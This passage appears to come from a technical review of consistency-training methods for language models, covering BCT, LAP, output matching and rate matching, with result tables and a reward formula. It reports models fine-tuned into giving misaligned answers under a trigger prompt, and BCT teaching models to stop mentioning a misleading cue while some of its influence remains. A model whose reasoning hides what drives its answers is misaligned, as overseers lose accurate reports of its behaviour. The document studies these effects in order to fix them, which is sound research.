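| Training | Llama 3 8B: worst | Llama 3 8B: average | Mistral 7B: worst | Mistral 7B: average |
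|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Output matching | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 |

The paper claims worst-case gains of 0.5 to 4 points, but in this table LAP improves on plain fine-tuning by 0.55 and 1.58 points. The 4-point figure may come from an ablation in which LAP scored 4.98 on Llama 3 8B. The same method, model and benchmark gave 1.99 in the main comparison, so if nothing else changed, scores vary between runs by more than the gains in this table.

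Output matching had the best worst-case score on Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the average by almost four points and the score on the original wording from 15.06 to 10.78. It seems to have made the replies more even in quality partly by making the good ones worse. LAP kept the average at or above that of plain fine-tuning on both models, which is a better argument for it than the worst-case scores.

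BCT can also carry over to wordings it hasn't seen, according to an experiment by Gautam and colleagues. They fine-tuned three models on harmful advice under a system prompt that described the harmful trait. The models then gave misaligned answers mainly when that prompt was present. On data about extreme sports, 29–40% of answers with the prompt were misaligned. One pass of BCT on at most 200 wrapped pairs reduced the rate to near zero. The targets were the models' own answers without the system prompt. Although BCT had used only the original wording, paraphrased and indirect versions of the prompt produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time after training. The team tested no hidden-state method on this task.

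### Matching rates instead of whole answers

BCT trains the model to reproduce an entire reply, including the reasoning. Since the reasoning for a clean prompt never mentions a misleading cue, BCT also teaches the model not to mention one. Imran and colleagues found that this can hide a cue's remaining influence. On questions where a cue had switched a model to the suggested wrong answer, both of the models they tested mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. A control model trained only on clean prompts didn't change in this way.

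Their alternative, rate matching, constrains only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $N$ answers, and a classifier marks each answer $y_i$ with $T_i=1$ if it shows the behaviour and $T_i=0$ if it doesn't. With $p_x$ as the resulting rate and $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the rate on the reference prompt, each answer earns the reward

$$
R_i=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})(T_i-p_x)
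$$

Suppose the model picks a wrong option 40% of the time when a cue suggests it and 5% of the time without the cue. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and one that doesn't gets $0.35\times0.4=0.14$, so reinforcement learning makes answers that follow the cue less common. Both rewards approach zero as the two rates converge, and neither depends on the content of the reasoning.

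Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on wrapped pairs with one type of cue, then tested them on that type and five others. On the type used in training, BCT reduced bias more than rate matching did. On the other five, the two methods did about equally well with Llama. With GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching reduced the average bias on those five, but BCT made no significant difference because it increased bias on one of them. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of the new cues, though it did reduce GPT-OSS-20B's mentions of the cue used in training.

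They argue that ACT also discourages a model from mentioning cues, because it trains the prompt's hidden states to match what they would be without the cue. Their experiments include only BCT, so this remains untested. There would be little reason for a model to mention a cue it had really stopped responding to. ACT would be harmful if it removed the information needed to report the cue but left some of the cue's influence.

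Rate matching needs a group of related prompts rather than exact pairs, and it doesn't require shared tokens, access to hidden states or a clean version. The target can be the average rate at which all the phrasings of a question produce a given answer. If three phrasings produce "Canberra" 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, training pulls all three toward 70%. The experiments used pairs with a clean prompt, so applying rate matching to paraphrases this way is only a proposal.

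It also takes far more computation per question. Training on 64 questions required 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in all. Someone also has to define the behaviour so that a classifier can recognise it, which is easy when the answer is a capital city and hard when it is advice on a letter.

Equal rates don't guarantee equal answers either. If two phrasings each produce "Canberra" 70% of the time and the samples are independent, both answers will be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42%, one user gets the right answer and the other doesn't.
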